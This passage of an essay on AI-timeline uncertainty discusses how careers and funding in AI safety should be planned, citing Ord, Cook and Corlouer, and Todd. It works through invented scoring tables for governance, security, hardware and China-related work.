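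| Expert in verification or incident reporting, without Chinese | A few months with China specialists | 2027 |
| China analyst who is new to AI | Six months to a year | 2027 or 2028 |
| Graduate with no Chinese | About five years | 2032 |
| Foreigner whom senior Chinese officials trust | Ten years or more | Late 2030s |

If AI arrives in 2028, the first four people can still contribute. The Mandarin speaker could translate Chinese safety rules for American officials or advise an AI company on how Chinese readers will interpret its announcements. The verification expert could draft the technical part of an incident agreement. Both could do this work without waiting for relations between the two countries to improve.

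The graduate could also take a junior research job on Chinese AI policy in 2027 and learn Mandarin in the evenings, rather than wait until 2032. She could then produce something useful by 2028, such as a careful comparison of the two countries' reporting rules. She would reach fluency later than a full-time student and would know fewer people in Beijing. AI translation would help her with documents, but it can't replace the years of acquaintance that make a Chinese official willing to speak frankly. If AI progress then slowed, she could still move to Beijing with a better idea of what she needed to learn.

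## Planning for the whole range of dates

Taking a junior research job on Chinese AI policy and learning Mandarin in the evenings is a hedge, because it is of some use whether AI arrives in 2028 or in 2040. Toby Ord thinks everyone working on AI risk should hedge together in a similar way. His *Broad Timelines*, the Forethought essay Greenblatt was answering in spring 2026, argues that people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long and ask how to act when nobody knows.

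### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. He thinks there is an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away.

The first of his two reasons for such a wide range is that well-informed people still disagree. In early 2025, Amodei expected AI comparable to a country full of geniuses by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Someone with a narrow range has to be almost sure that some equally well-informed people are wrong.

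The second is that most of the experts' own forecasts cover a wide range of dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of it arriving by then and about a 10% chance of it arriving after 2050. Ord converted Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A planner who prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore 65% of the probability.

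The first reason is weaker when some experts have seen newer evidence than others, as happened when METR published its study of Anthropic in November. But Lifland and Naam still drew very different conclusions from the available data, so a wide range remains sensible. A wide range doesn't determine how to divide the work, though. Greenblatt, for example, accepted that the range is wide but still told most people to concentrate on early dates.

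Ord also warns against two mistakes he expects governments to make. Because the date is uncertain, they may assume whichever one suits them, despite a substantial chance that it is wrong. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord thinks that will happen only when transformative AI is about to arrive, leaving them time for little more than crude emergency measures.

### Projects that may finish too late

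After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, Ord believed there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a substantial effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and reach enough readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If a book that comes too late is worthless, writing one still has about 80% of the expected value it would have if there were certain to be enough time.

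The 80% is slightly generous, because if AI arrived in the sixth year, readers would have only a year to act on the book. It also depends on the forecast. Greenblatt's spring figures gave an even chance of fully automated AI research within five years, which would leave only half the value. (His milestone would probably come somewhat before Ord's.)

Ord concedes that lateness isn't the only problem. Direct work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and this can reduce the relative value of a slow project by more than the risk of finishing late does. Suppose the book would be b times as valuable as the best quick alternative if neither problem existed, and that neglectedness multiplies the value of the quick work by m. The book is the better choice if

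0.8 × b > m, which means b > 1.25 × m

The book has to be 1.5 times as valuable to begin with if m is 1.2, and 3.75 times if m is 3. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still their best about half the time after they allow for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

Ord's examples of slow projects include Giving What We Can and AI governance itself. He and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose both examples knowing that they had succeeded. Someone starting a new field in 2027 should also count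 the attempts that failed, and may have less than ten years.

### Whether the field hedges enough

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, though he says he doesn't know how the field as a whole divides its effort.

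Some career advice fits his impression. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) asked readers to consider work that produces results sooner, whatever problem they work on. The organisation also said it would do less to build the wider effective altruism community, the kind of slow-growing project that Ord thinks people now underrate.

A reader of Ord's essay replied that the field hedges too little. He thought the field put too much effort into alignment and too little into delaying AI, even though researchers are less likely to solve alignment in time if AI comes soon. He had also seen almost no research on how to solve AI problems other than alignment if AI arrived early.

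Ord and this reader could both be right, because people may talk mostly about early arrival while doing work that would come too late to help if AI did arrive early. A researcher might expect transformative AI in 2029 and still spend 2027 on a paper whose proposals would take a legislature five years to adopt. To find out how well the field hedges, someone would have to estimate when each project would start to help, rather than ask the people running it when they expect transformative AI.

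Another suggestion, made in reply to Delaney, is to prepare now for AI arriving early and leave the other work until later, if AI has not arrived by then. Waiting makes sense for research that a team could start just as well in 2030, but not for the slow community building that Delaney treated as an exception.

Some ways of hedging against uncertain timelines require almost no sacrifice. Ord suggests that people who take long timelines seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, and should avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late. For example, an advocate for an AI law can tell legislators that transformative AI could arrive before 2030 without saying that it will.

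### Which work to do first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord asked how the value of work depends on when people do it. He identified one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early. The examples in the table are not his.

| Effect | Better done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness: people see distant problems poorly | Later | Before 2026, most security plans covered theft by outsiders and not attacks by a company's own agents |
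| Course setting: a change of direction helps more the sooner it comes | Earlier | Deciding what a treaty must verify before engineers design the chips |
| Self-improvement: a lasting skill has more years of use | Earlier | Learning Mandarin |
| Growth: early effort produces more effort later | Earlier | Training security researchers who then train others |
| Serial depth: some steps can't start until others finish | Earlier | Prototype, chip design and manufacture |

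Ord thought that, because of nearsightedness, specific research in 2014 might easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work that changed the field's direction or helped it grow might be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the direct research on particular risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or attracts academics to the subject.

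This advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, and his own median estimate is now 12 years away, so the same reasoning now favours much more direct work.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested that projects need to start at most a couple of years ahead. Serial depth can matter much more for new safety features in chips, since a larger budget in the last year couldn't replace the years of research and design before it.

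Nearsightedness is still a reason to prefer flexible resources when AI may be far away. Ord's examples include money, political influence and people who care about the problem, because others can later use them for whatever turns out to matter.

### How fast funders should spend

Money is the most flexible of these resources, and funders can divide it between dates simply by saving some of it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model of how fast they should spend. A single funder chooses each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers, and the rest of the money grows. The funder wants to maximise

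U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well given the research and influence built up by then, and d is a discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Apart from the discount, this is the same weighted sum as before, with Q in place of g. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again.

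They estimated the average share of the funder's capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3%. If the problem is hard, only heavy spending can reach the steep part of the curve when AGI is coming soon, but funders do better to let their money grow first when AGI is far off.

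The results depend on around 40 inputs that the user can set. Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". Among his assumptions were:

- the funder's money grows by 20% a year at first, falling towards 8.5%
- influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, because the companies that funders have influenced may fall behind
- influence eventually costs 50 times as much as it did in 2015, because of competition
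- doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% more to the stock of research
- nothing the funder does changes when AGI arrives

The second and third assumptions favour spending on influence soon, because it will cost more later. But influence fades quickly, so spending on it very early is wasteful if AGI is far away. The last assumption excludes campaigns for a pause, which work by changing p(t). Cook and Corlouer thought their biggest omission was research by people the funder doesn't pay, especially if AGI comes late. If outsiders will do most of the research anyway, the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters.

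The model's input for effective altruism's wealth, which Cook had put at $32.3 billion, went out of date within weeks, when FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's owner, Sam Bankman-Fried, held $17 billion of that total. In the model, halving the funder's starting money cuts the discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. Such a loss may also justify slower spending, because a funder with much less money does better to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve.

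Later that month, Cook replaced his single guesses with ranges and looked for the spending rates that did best across all of them. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% after that. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% even if AGI is expected soon, though its author says the model isn't correct. So the 35% rate comes from one extreme case, and funders who are unsure about most of the inputs have much less reason to spend that fast.

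If a funder's resources are still growing quickly, it can make sense to keep some for dates after the most likely year for AGI, because most of the probability usually lies after that year. In Kokotajlo's forecast, 73% of it did. In a second version of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, effort peaks after the most likely year. A reader who commented on the paper wondered whether this meant the model was wrong. He also thought the 2% discount rate was far too high.

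Funders now spend much faster than they did in 2022. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, less than a tenth of what it is on track to commit in 2026. Judging whether funders are spending fast enough requires knowing how much capital they have. Manifund's total of $1.85 billion for 2026 would be 5% of their capital if they had $37 billion, but 35% if they had $5.3 billion.

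Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, also estimated how much a funder gains from a better forecast, using two AGI forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that switched from near-certainty in one forecast to near-certainty in the other, and changed its spending to match, would gain about 20–40% by its own new estimate. Changing the probability of either forecast by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain. In Cook's main example, expecting AGI too late was worse than expecting it too early, but the reverse was true if making AGI go well is hard. A funder therefore gains more by avoiding near-certainty than by following every small change in the forecasts.

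### Why people with the same forecast should plan differently

A funder can support a Chinese safety institute and a team of security engineers at the same time, but an individual has to choose which kind of work to do. Delaney advises officials to plan for earlier dates than high-school students, even when their forecasts are identical. This follows from the students having more room to improve.

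In May 2026, when he published a new edition of his career guide, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios in an interview with 80,000 Hours. AI companies might automate their own research within a couple of years, they might need until the early 2030s because of bottlenecks such as slower growth in compute, or progress might stall for decades. He said that someone who has spent ten years rising to an influential government post might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Qureshi, who interviewed him, wrote in her summary that timing your impact well means weighing your career stage against the urgency of the risks.

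A person's ability to help rises with experience, while the leverage of each unit of ability falls as more people join the field. The best year to aim for is the one in which ability multiplied by leverage is highest. Todd said it is the year in which the two curves cross, but the product can peak in a different year. In this invented example, leverage falls by 20% a year, the graduate improves quickly at first, and the official improves by 5% a year.

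| Years from now | Leverage | Graduate's ability | Graduate's impact | Official's ability | Official's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 4.2 |

The official can do the most this year, and the graduate in about three years. When leverage falls by 20% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises a person's ability by more than 25%. Both still have to weight each year by how likely it is to matter, and short timelines would move their plans earlier. Todd concluded that most people should plan for a date slightly later than the shortest scenario, and that established people can concentrate on the shortest.

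In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd said that the horizon for a career is the years in which a person can do the most good, not the date of AGI. Those years may extend well past AGI if the takeoff is slow, so he recommended planning at least five to ten years ahead. The longer the horizon, the more weight he gives to career capital and to trying out different kinds of work.

Todd gave the example of someone who could become 20% more productive by training for a year. He said they would make up for the lost year in roughly four or five years, so the training would be worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly too optimistic if they do no useful work while training. Over five years they would produce 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work, compared with 5 without training. They would break even after six years, including the year of training, or after five if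 the training made them 25% more productive. Todd thought many people could gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

For people who want to change fields within months, he recommended a short course on AI risk, then conversations with people at organisations they might join. They could ask these people how to become the best possible candidate in the next three months. The next steps are to apply for many jobs and fellowships, and to finish a small piece of real work to show employers. Anyone who gets no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere before trying again. This plan suits the graduate well, because she would find out within months whether she can get an AI policy job, and could still start her China training in autumn 2027.

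### Four paths under two forecasts

We can now apply the formula to all four kinds of work. The scores below are all invented, for someone who could start work in governance or security almost immediately but would have to learn about chips or China from scratch.

| Good done if AI arrives | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Security | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
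| Hardware | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| China | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |

An early forecast might give the four periods probabilities of 35%, 30%, 15% and 20%, and a late one 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. Even the late forecast is somewhat earlier than Ord's, since it puts more than half the probability before 2037. Under the early forecast, governance scores 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 7.8. The other totals are calculated the same way.

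| | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 7.8 | 6.35 |
| Security | 6.85 | 5.2 |
| Hardware | 4.65 | 5.75 |
| China | 4.55 | 7.55 |

China-related work moves from last place to first, although nothing has changed except the probabilities. Governance does fairly well under both forecasts because it has no very low score in any period. Suppose this person doesn't know which forecast to trust and gives the early one a probability w. Governance is better than China-related work if

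7.8w + 6.35(1 − w) > 4.55w + 7.55(1 − w)

which is true whenever w is above about 27%. She would therefore have to be quite confident in the late forecast to choose China.

Personal fit can matter more than the forecast. If she already spoke some Chinese and got on unusually well with Chinese colleagues, she might do twice as much good in China-related work as the table shows. Her total for it under the early forecast would then be 9.1, compared with 7.8 for governance. Anything above about 1.7 times the table's figure would be enough to put China-related work ahead. She would probably learn more about her fit from two years of trying the work than from two years of reading forecasts.

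The ranking can't show which of the four is best, because the scores are guesses and some of the gaps are small. If security scored 11 before 2029 instead of 8, it would beat governance under the early forecast, and someone who thinks AI agents are likely to cause a disaster soon could easily defend an 11. Adjusting the scores is less likely to reverse the change in China policy's place in the ranking, which comes from the long training and the expectation that China will matter more later. Someone who is already fluent in Chinese and knows AI policy would have a much higher score for the first period, and the forecast would affect their choice much less.

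The graduate's scores would differ too. As a newcomer, she might score only 3, 6, 6 and 5 in governance. Her governance total would then be 4.75 under the early forecast, compared with 4.55 for China, and 5.25 under the late one, compared with 7.55 for China. Under the early forecast, the totals are close enough that she could reasonably choose based on the quality of her job offers.

A funder shouldn't give everything to the field with the highest total, because the first few million dollars in a field usually achieve more than the next few. If the good done in each field is its total multiplied by the square root of the money spent there, the best share of the money for each field is proportional to the square of its total.

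| Best share of the budget | Early forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 41% | 26% |
| Security | 31% | 17% |
| Hardware | 14% | 21% |
| China | 14% | 36% |

All four kinds of work merit funding under either forecast. A person who switched from the early forecast to the late one might change careers, while a large funder would move about 29% of its budget. The shares apply to the field's whole budget, so a small donor should first find out what others already fund. If governance received half the money, she could do more good by giving her whole donation to China-related work or hardware, even if she expected AI to arrive early.
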